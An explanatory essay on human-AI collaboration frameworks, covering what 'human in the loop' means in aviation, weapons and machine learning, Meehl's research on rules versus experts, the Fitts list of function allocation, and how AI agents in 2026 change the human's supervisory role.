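# Human-AI collaboration frameworks and the changing role of the human in the loop

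## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Human-AI collaboration is the sharing of decisions and work between people and computer systems. Since the middle of the twentieth century, before the subject had this name, engineers and psychologists have asked which tasks in a cockpit, control room or office should go to a machine, and what remains for the people who work beside it. Their frameworks include lists that assign tasks, scales that grade how much a machine takes over, and rules for passing a case from one to the other. Over the same decades, the person's role has moved from operating the machine by hand towards supervising it, teaching it, taking its advice or approving its work. "Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for nearly all of these roles, so its meaning is unclear unless the speaker specifies which one.

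### One loan, four arrangements

An applicant asks a bank for 15,000 euros to replace a delivery van. The file holds two years of accounts, a credit history with one missed payment, and a letter explaining it. In the simplest arrangement, a loan officer reads the file and decides alone, so the application waits if the officer is ill.

Suppose the bank now buys a program that uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. It estimates a 91 percent chance and recommends approval. The officer reads the estimate alongside the letter and may follow it or not. In this arrangement, called decision support, the machine informs or advises and a person decides. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that two people in the same position may differ in whether they form their judgement independently of the system or through it, and that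 a person's value as a check often depends on this. An officer who reaches a view before seeing the estimate can at least notice if the two disagree.

The advised officer is also a human in the loop, meaning a person whose action the system needs before its decision takes effect. If the bank reverses the order of work, so that the program decides, draws up the contract and holds it until the officer signs, the officer is no longer advised but is still in the loop. The officer doesn't weigh the case from the beginning, yet no money moves without a signature. Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. They call such a person a "gate", and the officer qualifies even if the compulsory sign-off has become routine.

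Other authors define the term differently. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), following work by Natarajan and colleagues, uses "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which people remain the main decision-makers and the machine supplies analysis. It keeps "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and a person steps in selectively. By that definition, the officer with the 91 percent estimate is not a human in the loop. The distinction matters because an advisory program needs to be tested on whether it improves the officer's decisions, while a program that makes the decisions needs to be tested on its own accuracy. However, the term "decision support" already covers the advisory case.

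Next, the bank lets the program send the offer by itself at five o'clock, while an officer watches the list of pending offers and can stop any of them. The officer is now a human on the loop, meaning someone who watches a system act by itself and can step in. In Baum and Laux's terms, the gate has become a "switch". The quickest way to tell a switch from a gate is by what happens if the officer does nothing, since the offer then goes out only with a switch.

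Finally, the bank sends the watching officer to other work. The machine decides and acts with no person involved in the individual case, which is full automation. A manager still chose the lowest acceptable chance of repayment, and an auditor may read through the week's decisions on Friday. Baum and Laux count both as on the loop, in an "anticipatory" and an "asynchronous" mode, because both can change how the process runs in future. But neither can help the applicant with the van, who was refused on Tuesday, so for that person the decision was fully automatic. If the bank instead held every decision until the Friday review, the auditor could still stop this one, and Baum and Laux class that arrangement with live watching. Their test is whether the person can act before the decision takes effect, however long the delay.

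Whether a person is in the loop depends on which decision is meant. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before changing lanes, picks a route that the driver can override, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and outside the loop for the braking. The same question arises with loans. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself constitute an automated decision. If the score is the decision, a loan officer who becomes involved only afterwards is outside the loop for that decision.

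### Three origins of one phrase

Some of the confusion over the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its three separate origins, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In aviation the person is there to prevent harm, in weapons systems to authorise force, and in machine learning to supply labels and feedback.

The aviation sense comes from control engineering, where the loop is a physical circuit. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find what may be one of the earliest drawings of this circuit running through a human operator in work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines. Writers on cockpits then used the word slightly differently. When Mica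 Endsley and Esin Kiris described poor "out-of-the-loop" performance in 1995, they were mainly concerned, on Wilson and colleagues' reading, with information, because an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing copes badly when it fails. A pilot can therefore be out of the loop by not steering or by not knowing what the automation is doing. The everyday request to "keep me in the loop" has only the second sense, since the person making it wants to be told things and does not normally expect to have to act on them.

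In the debate on weapons, the phrase "in the loop" concerns permission to use force. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three categories that were already common. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon acts without any human input. South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry gun for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. The gun could detect a person two miles away in daylight but needed a soldier's command to fire. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, gave its operator about half a second to override it.

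Human Rights Watch treats an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous where human supervision is very limited, and half a second allows hardly any. Baum and Laux would still describe the operator as on the loop, but would say that this position does not amount to oversight, which requires the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop the system. Their classification seems better because it lets a critic accept that someone was watching and still ask whether the watching could have made any difference.

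In the machine-learning sense, which is the furthest from the other two, the person helps to build or improve the model. In active learning, for instance, the program selects the examples with the least certain predictions for a person to label. The bank might employ an analyst to mark payments on old statements as wages or gifts. That analyst is in the loop in this sense but never sees the application for the van. A bank could therefore advertise a human in the loop because of the analyst's work, yet decide every loan automatically.

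Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of "human in the loop" "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They observe that learning loops do not exist to provide oversight. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether it refers to training or to decisions in use, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether any evidence shows that effect. They would also drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a robot's control circuit, the instruction returns to the place the measurement came from, but a loan decision does not ordinarily flow back to the accounts, credit history and letter it was based on. They are right about the metaphor, but their objection is weaker against the distinction between a gate and a switch, which can be stated without mentioning loops.

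Lawyers have added a looser meaning. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". This includes the officer who signs but excludes the analyst labelling old statements. The definition is looser because the person must be involved in the decision but need not be necessary to it. Crootof and colleagues consider it misleading, but adopt it because it matches how most regulators think.

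With AI agents, which carry out many steps toward a goal with little direction in between, the three older meanings all apply to one person. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the user of an agent must prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and the user's responses may also help train later models. The user also has more to check. Earlier systems produced a single prediction or risk score, while language models produce long texts with no one correct answer to compare them with, and agents produce sequences of actions faster than a user can review them. An agent at the bank might request payslips, write to an employer, draft the contract and transfer the money. Each of those steps could have a gate, a switch or nothing, so it is no longer enough to ask whether a person is in the loop of "the decision".

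### From task lists to agents

The main ideas arrived in roughly this order:

- 1951: A report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people.
- 1960: J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close working partnership between people and computers, which he called symbiosis.
- 1978: Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything.
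- 1983: Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation erodes the skills an operator needs when it fails.
- 1999: Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program may start, interrupt or hand over a step.
- 2010s: Machine-learning teams made human labelling a regular stage in producing a model.
- 2022: Researchers at OpenAI described how they had trained language models to follow instructions by using people's feedback on the answers.
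- 2025 and 2026: AI agents came into wide use with requests for the user's approval along the way, and coding agents changed how they ask for it.

The American psychologist Licklider began his proposal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) by examining his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he logged what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he found that his choice of what to work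 on had depended to an embarrassing degree on whether the clerical labour was feasible.

Licklider gave the clerical work to the computer. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very improbable situations, because there are so many of these that some are likely to occur. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the routine work between decisions. Licklider contrasted this with the large control systems of his day, which he called "semi-automatic". Their designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, and the people who remained mostly did what nobody had managed to automate. The two arrangements might look alike to an outside observer, but in Licklider's the computer supports the person's thinking.

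Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the idea of the computer as colleague to Licklider and contrasts him with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 treated the computer as a tool for raising human ability. The contrast is useful, but Tong goes too far in calling Licklider's partnership "co-equal", since Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition.

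Licklider did not expect the symbiosis between people and computers to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusive to it, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

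### Back in and out again

Over this history, people were taken out of some decisions and brought back into others, and both were still happening in 2026. A list of dates alone makes it look as if people steadily withdrew from decisions.

In weapons systems, the operator's role can shift from being *in* the loop to being *on* it, or back again. Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar from the early 1990s, and was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's current definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Some two decades later, the US Air Force expected its people to move increasingly from being in the loop to being on it, according to Human Rights Watch. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the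 loop. In the field, however, an operator reportedly made the final decision on each target, and so was back in the loop. Just Security attributes this choice to both the design of the system and the procedures for using it.

That choice can be revised. The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this standard has no agreed definition. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive on such weapons, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons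 Rules*.

In civilian law, Crootof and colleagues found that existing rules require or encourage a person's involvement in some algorithmic decisions and discourage or prohibit it in others. Washington State has brought people back into some health benefit decisions. According to the Social Science Research Council, a law there requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit. The law does not require this review for approvals.

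People can also keep a formal role in a decision after they stop meaningfully taking part in it. Mitchell and colleagues describe users of AI agents who get so many approval requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Each approval is still necessary, so these users remain in the loop by the causal definition.

Others expect to move people out of the loop deliberately and gradually. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), participants agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many anticipated a shift to a human on the loop. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and thought that growing confidence in a system would make it possible to "incrementally release the human". A defence-surveillance case was an exception, because national law there makes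 a person responsible for lethal decisions and so rules out the shift, however capable the technology becomes.

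## Full automation: the argument for leaving people out

The best-known argument for full automation comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who set it out in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and returned to it in *Science* in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. Its first premise is that a fixed rule predicts better than an expert on many repeated judgements. Its second is that experts who may override the rule do so wrongly more often than rightly. If both are true, the expert's involvement makes the decisions worse on the whole, and an organisation that wants accurate decisions should leave the expert out.

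### Rules against experts

Meehl compared two ways of combining facts to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table based on past outcomes produces the prediction. "Clinical" here includes the judgments of parole boards and admissions deans as well as doctors.

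The comparison between formulas and experts concerns only how information is combined, because the information itself may include expert judgements. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. The study used a 30-item scale, and some items required interpretation, such as whether a patient's character was more anal than oral. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 percent for the psychiatric staff. The clinical impressions were evidently useful, but a weighted sum combined them better than the staff did.

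The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the type of offence, and counted how many were favourable. Meehl's book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compares this count with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30 and 51 percent of the time, against 69 percent for the count. They had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) uses a cut-off of ten favourable facts and reports that the count was right 86 percent of the time for success and 51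 percent for failure, so the size of its lead seems to depend on the cut-off.

Extra information did not make the experts more accurate than a simple equation. In 1939 a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For the men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades, compared with 0.45 for the clerk's. For the women, the correlations were 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the clerk.

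By 1954, Meehl had 16 to 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinical ones, depending on how strictly one counted. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good or better. He still thought it was too early to generalise broadly, because nearly all the studies dealt with recovery from psychosis, reoffending or success in training.

Later evidence is much broader. A meta-analysis published in 2000 by William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy of firms. Recht reports that the rule was clearly better in 46 percent of the studies, the two were about equal in 48 percent, and the expert was clearly better in just under 6 percent. Recht gives the margin for "clearly" as five percentage points, but Grove and Meehl, in an earlier account of the same analysis, put it at about ten, as between 50 and 60 percent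 correct. The experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference. A second meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions and favoured the rule in 52 percent and the expert in 10 percent.

The first premise is therefore well supported if it means that the rule is seldom less accurate than human judgment. In nearly half of Grove's studies the rule was not clearly more accurate, so the case for using it in those settings rests on cost. Meehl estimated that a case conference at the US Veterans Administration cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

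Recht argues that rules win almost by definition, because of how researchers score the contest. Every prediction receives a penalty once the outcome is known, and the method with the lowest average penalty wins. Take all the people whose recorded facts are identical. Let *q* be the share of them for whom the event happens, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for predicting *p* when it happens and when it doesn't. The average penalty for the group is then:

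q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

This expression contains nothing about any single person, so the best *p* depends only on *q* and the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error (the Brier score), the best *p* is *q*. Suppose 91 of every 100 loan applicants with a certain record repay. The best prediction for each is then 91 percent, and a table of past repayments will come close to it as long as future applicants resemble past ones. A loan officer who looks at the same record can at best match the best prediction.

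Meehl accepted that this reasoning covers only questions with few possible answers and machine-readable data, and he left open-ended questions to clinicians. The reasoning also assumes that the officer knows nothing beyond the record.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard counterexample. A formula based on a professor's age, occupation and past habits gives a probability of 0.84 that he will go to the cinema on Friday night. An observer then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to stay with 0.84. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, but an observer can see one at once. This looks like a good reason to let experts override formulas in general.

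Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 700 right. An expert agrees with it in 800 cases, so both get the same number of those right. In the other 200, the expert overrides the rule, and exactly one of them is right. If the expert is right in 110 of those, the expert finishes with 720 right, 20 more than the rule. But the studies show that experts hardly ever beat the rule, so their overrides are rarely right more than half the time. Grove and Meehl conclude that overrides "tend to be incorrect". That slightly overstates the result, because when the expert and the rule tie, the overrides are right as often as they are wrong.

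Meehl's book also contains a more direct test, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces. Fourteen counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline significant. When the poor predictors among them could use the statistical table, they did as well as the good ones, but they might have done better still by adopting its predictions unchanged. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded more generally that experts who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions.

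Real broken legs are unusually easy to judge. As Grove and Meehl point out, anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows how a broken leg limits movement. When a parole board senses that a prisoner has changed, both the change and its effect on reoffending are much less certain. The odds are also against the person who overrides a rule. Of the 100 loan applicants above, 91 will repay, so a rule that approves them all makes nine mistakes. An officer who rejects ten of them makes fewer mistakes than the rule only if at least six of the ten would have defaulted. Choosing ten at random would catch about one defaulter. Experts may not notice when their overrides do more harm than good, because people remember the errors an override prevented better than those it caused.

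Grove and Meehl concede that although each kind of rare fact may be very uncommon, there are many kinds, and together they could affect a sizeable group of people. Experts might handle these cases well and still do worse than a rule overall, because most of their disagreements with it probably come from weighing ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that 20 of the 200 overrides rest on genuine broken legs and 18 of those are right, while only 75 of the other 180 are. The expert is then right in 93 of the 200 cases and the rule in 107. If the expert could override the rule only in the 20 broken-leg cases, the two together would be right in 123.

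For this reason, Grove and Meehl recommended a high threshold for overriding if research supported the idea, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested it. Under the same principle, a bank could let an officer correct a payment that the bank had wrongly recorded as missed and then run the program again, but not reject an applicant because their letter seemed insincere.

The premises therefore don't quite justify leaving the expert out altogether. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formalizes this point with two assumptions that can both be true. What it calls Meehl's postulate holds if the machine is right more often than the person both when the condition in question is present and when it is absent. Its broken-leg condition holds if the person sometimes catches the machine's errors of either kind. Meehl's postulate implies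 that always following the machine is more accurate than always following the person, but some combination of the two might be more accurate still.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Bail is a harder test of the argument because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases from New York City and simulated letting it choose whom to jail. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime.

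Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free, so when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score it on. A researcher could fill the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had the same record, but this assumes that the judge saw nothing relevant outside the record. If the judge jailed a man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, this method will make the algorithm look safer than it is.

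Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the defendants lenient judges had released and have the algorithm choose some of them to jail, until the jailing rate matched a strict judge's. The real outcome was known for everyone the algorithm left free, because a judge had already released them.

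*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) deals with the gap in another way, by analysing the researchers' own randomised trial of a pretrial risk-assessment tool. They randomised which cases came with the tool's recommendation. In every case, a judge decided whether to impose cash bail, which makes a defendant's release depend on a payment. The researchers scored each decision against what the defendant would have done without cash bail.

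Suppose cases are randomly split into 1,000 with the recommendation and 1,000 without. Randomisation helps because it makes *R*, the number of defendants who would offend if released without cash bail, about the same in both groups, even though nobody knows *R*.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, offended | 140 | 150 |
| Given cash bail | 300 | 280 |
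| Given cash bail needlessly | 300 − (R − 140) | 280 − (R − 150) |
| Total mistakes | 580 − R | 580 − R |

In this example, the advice changed some decisions but did not reduce the number of mistakes, and we can work this out without knowing *R*. But the method requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

In the real trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions on cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that both the risk score and a large language model would have done worse in the judge's place. This comparison is harder because the algorithms never decided a group of cases themselves, and the unknown outcomes no longer cancel out.

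So the first premise is false for these two algorithms and this decision. The trial doesn't refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who tested a different algorithm, trained specifically on many past cases, and it is weak evidence about language models newer than the one it tested. But it is a reason not to adopt a rule simply because rules usually outperform human judgment. Grove and Meehl thought a borrowed formula was easy to check, since a clerk could tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. In a bail court, though, the clerk would have no outcome to count for anyone the court had kept in jail.

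### What accuracy leaves undecided

Even a rule that predicts better than every judge may be predicting the wrong thing. Recht notes that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that the statistical score omits. For example, a bail algorithm scored only on new offences gives no weight to the job a defendant loses by spending a month in jail. In reply to a related complaint, Grove and Meehl argue that anyone who chooses an action is relying on some prediction about its effects, and might as well predict well. That is true, but predicting reoffending well doesn't determine how to weigh it against a lost job. A legislature or a court could set such weights in advance and put them into the rule, so the objection is strongest where the relevant considerations vary too much between cases to list.

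Rules also go out of date, so technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems. Medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, although Recht says they become ineffective within a few years. Experts' habits also become outdated, and Grove and Meehl argue that a clinic whose staff keeps changing has no better guarantee that its judgements still fit its patients. Full automation still needs somebody to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, even if that person never handles individual cases.

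Finally, someone must answer for the decision. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation succeeds and whose doctor replies that statistics don't matter because every patient is unique. The patient would rightly be annoyed, but the patient is choosing whether to have the operation, and a defendant does not choose to go to jail. A defendant may reasonably want a reason based on their own conduct and a person who can correct a mistake. The official who adopted the rule can take responsibility for its overall record without having seen the defendant's file. A right of appeal to someone who can reopen the case would answer much of this objection without involving a person in every decision, although some laws go further and restrict fully automated decisions.

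## Function allocation: giving each task to whoever does it better

Meehl compared experts and rules on whole decisions, but most jobs contain many tasks, and whoever is better at one may be worse at another. Function allocation means assigning each task in a system to a person or a machine. The oldest method is to give each task to whichever does it better. At the bank, a program might add up two years of accounts while an officer phones the applicant about the missed payment.

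### The 1951 list

In 1951 ten researchers, with the psychologist Paul Fitts as editor, wrote an 84-page report to guide research on future air traffic control. They wanted "a general answer to the problem of dividing responsibility between men and machines". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the eleven statements they arrived at, which amount to this:

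| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively (working out what follows from given premises), including calculation |
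| Reasoning inductively (generalising from cases) | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Taken literally, it implies that a designer should automate everything on the right and leave the rest to the operator. But the report compared people only with "present-day machines", and Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not "foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". They also recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might affect who should do a task. In 1962 Fitts called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". Even so, a 1997 review found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation.

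De Winter and Dodou think the Fitts list has lasted because it captures the main pattern in automation, which is that machines take over the functions they perform better and people keep the rest. They treat the list as an explanation of how existing systems divide work, not as a manual for engineers. Their argument supports this general rule more than it supports the list's eleven entries. The rule would still hold if every entry were wrong, but a designer deciding what to automate next needs to know which entries are right.

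### From comparison to replacement

In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan argued that comparing people with machines favors the machines, because the designer has to describe the person's task in terms that suit a machine, such as speed and error rate. Once engineers have that description, they can generally build a machine that meets it better than a person does, so the more comparable people become to machines, the less they are needed. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason described this as a paradox in which a machine should do any task that can be described exactly, while the remaining tasks need a person's "ill-defined flexibility". On this view, the designer can allocate tasks without comparing people and machines.

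De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox is fallacious, because the list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. That was a good answer in 1951, but machine learning has weakened it. Nobody can write down exactly how a loan officer judges a letter explaining a missed payment, but a developer with thousands of such letters and a record of who repaid can train a model on them and compare its accuracy with the officer's. The comparison requires a way to score the result, but not a description of how to reach it, so Jordan's worry now extends to tasks that nobody can describe.

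The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gave a present-day version of the paradox in September 2026. Narayanan argued that people can hand to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and will keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan expects this work to remain a human bottleneck, and welcomes that because it helps people stay in control.

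The human's advantage depends on whether the work in between stays hard to formalise. Suppose an officer notices that the applicant would be better off leasing a van than borrowing to buy one. Suggesting a lease was nobody's task until then. If the bank adds it to the procedure, a program can consider it for every later applicant. The officer then keeps an advantage only as long as there are new things to notice.

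Even when a machine can do a task, a person may be cheaper. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Jordan's argument shows that a machine could take the person's place, but not that an employer would want to pay for it.

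### How automation changes the remaining work

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected the question of who does what. They argued that function allocation rests on the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. They also denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses. A new machine changes what the people around it are good and bad at, often in ways its designers did not expect. Dekker and Woods advised developers to ask instead how to make automation an effective "team player".

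Suppose a loan officer spends 40 minutes collecting figures from the accounts and 20 minutes judging the application. The bank buys a program that collects the figures. The officer now spends 10 minutes checking them, and judging the application takes 30 minutes because the officer no longer learns the accounts by working through them. The bank saves 20 minutes instead of 40, and after a year the officer may be worse at spotting a false invoice. The 1951 report warned of a similar loss of skill in pilots, who might forget how to land by hand if they routinely used automatic landing equipment.

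OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes coding agents taking over much of the troubleshooting of research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

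By October, more than two-thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The agents create a new task for people, keeping track of them, and produce more work for people to check. On October 6 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

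Gavan Lintern, a human-factors researcher, replied to Dekker and his colleagues that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation, because engineers still have to decide who does what. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of human-machine teamwork are hard to test and don't say explicitly whether to automate a particular function. Lintern is right that the question can't be dropped, since somebody at the bank must decide whether the program collects the figures. But his reply doesn't answer the observation that automation creates new work. After each change, the designer needs to list the officer's tasks again, including the new work of checking, and repeat the comparison.

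In *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) kept the list format but stopped comparing people and machines to see which was better. Their "un-Fitts list" says that machines need people to keep them aligned to the context, keep them stable when the world changes and repair their categories, and that people build machines to stay informed about events and correct their own perceptions, among other things. For example, if the bank's program recognises only employees and business owners, somebody has to notice that applicants have begun to earn money through delivery apps and add a category for them.

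This is more useful to a designer than two separate columns, because it identifies the points where the person and the machine have to exchange something. But it describes people as highly adaptable and machines as poor at adapting, without saying what period this applies to. Woods co-wrote it in the same year that he and Dekker called the belief in fixed strengths a "false idea".

### The list in late 2026

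Critics also object that the 1951 list is static. They say it gives each task to one party permanently, although either might do it acceptably, and this objection led researchers to study allocation case by case. They also point out that machines improve. The list was deliberately limited to comparing people with the machines of its day, so it needs revising, and some entries need it much more than others.

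Four of the six advantages it gave to people no longer hold as general statements. Instruments can register single photons, so the eye is no longer better at detecting faint light. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that surpassed people at recognising faces and reading lips under certain conditions. Computers store far more than anyone can remember. Language models can pick out a relevant fact from more text than a person could read, though they cannot recall facts that were never written down.

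The clearest reversal is in inductive reasoning. According to the 1951 report, nobody had built a machine that could do it. Machine learning is induction because a program finds a general pattern in past cases and applies it to a new one. The bank's estimate that the applicant has a 91 percent chance of repaying is an induction from earlier borrowers.

How well machines can improvise now depends on the setting. Anthropic has described its model Claude diagnosing a broken software pipeline, repairing it, testing the repair and then asking an engineer whether to deploy it. But in a study of physical tasks, Anthropic found that robots can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled environments.

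Judgement, which Fitts's colleagues assigned to people, was too broad a category. It can mean predicting an outcome from a record, which simple formulas could already do as well as experts at the time. It can also mean deciding what is worth doing, where people still have an advantage, though it is shrinking. In November 2026, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement. According to The Rundown AI, they credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in coming up with ideas would last.

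In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, including graphic design and planning research projects. They held the models' work to the standards they expect of human work. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average.

More of the machines' column is still true. Machines remain ahead in speed, force, routine work and doing many things at once. In 1951 their lead in deduction was largely in calculation, and it has since grown to include proving new theorems. The exception is erasing information completely. Developers can still do this with ordinary computer memory, but they have no reliable way to remove a single fact that a language model learned in training.

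### Smaller tasks, with dates

Even a corrected version of the 1951 list would be too coarse for AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), their estimated success rate between August 1 and October 18 was 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A designer using the 1951 list might well have predicted the reverse, because monitoring a training run sounds like perceiving patterns and exercising judgement, while programming sounds like deduction.

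The rates also change fast. Between March and October, unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise may be due to researchers changing what they assign to agents.

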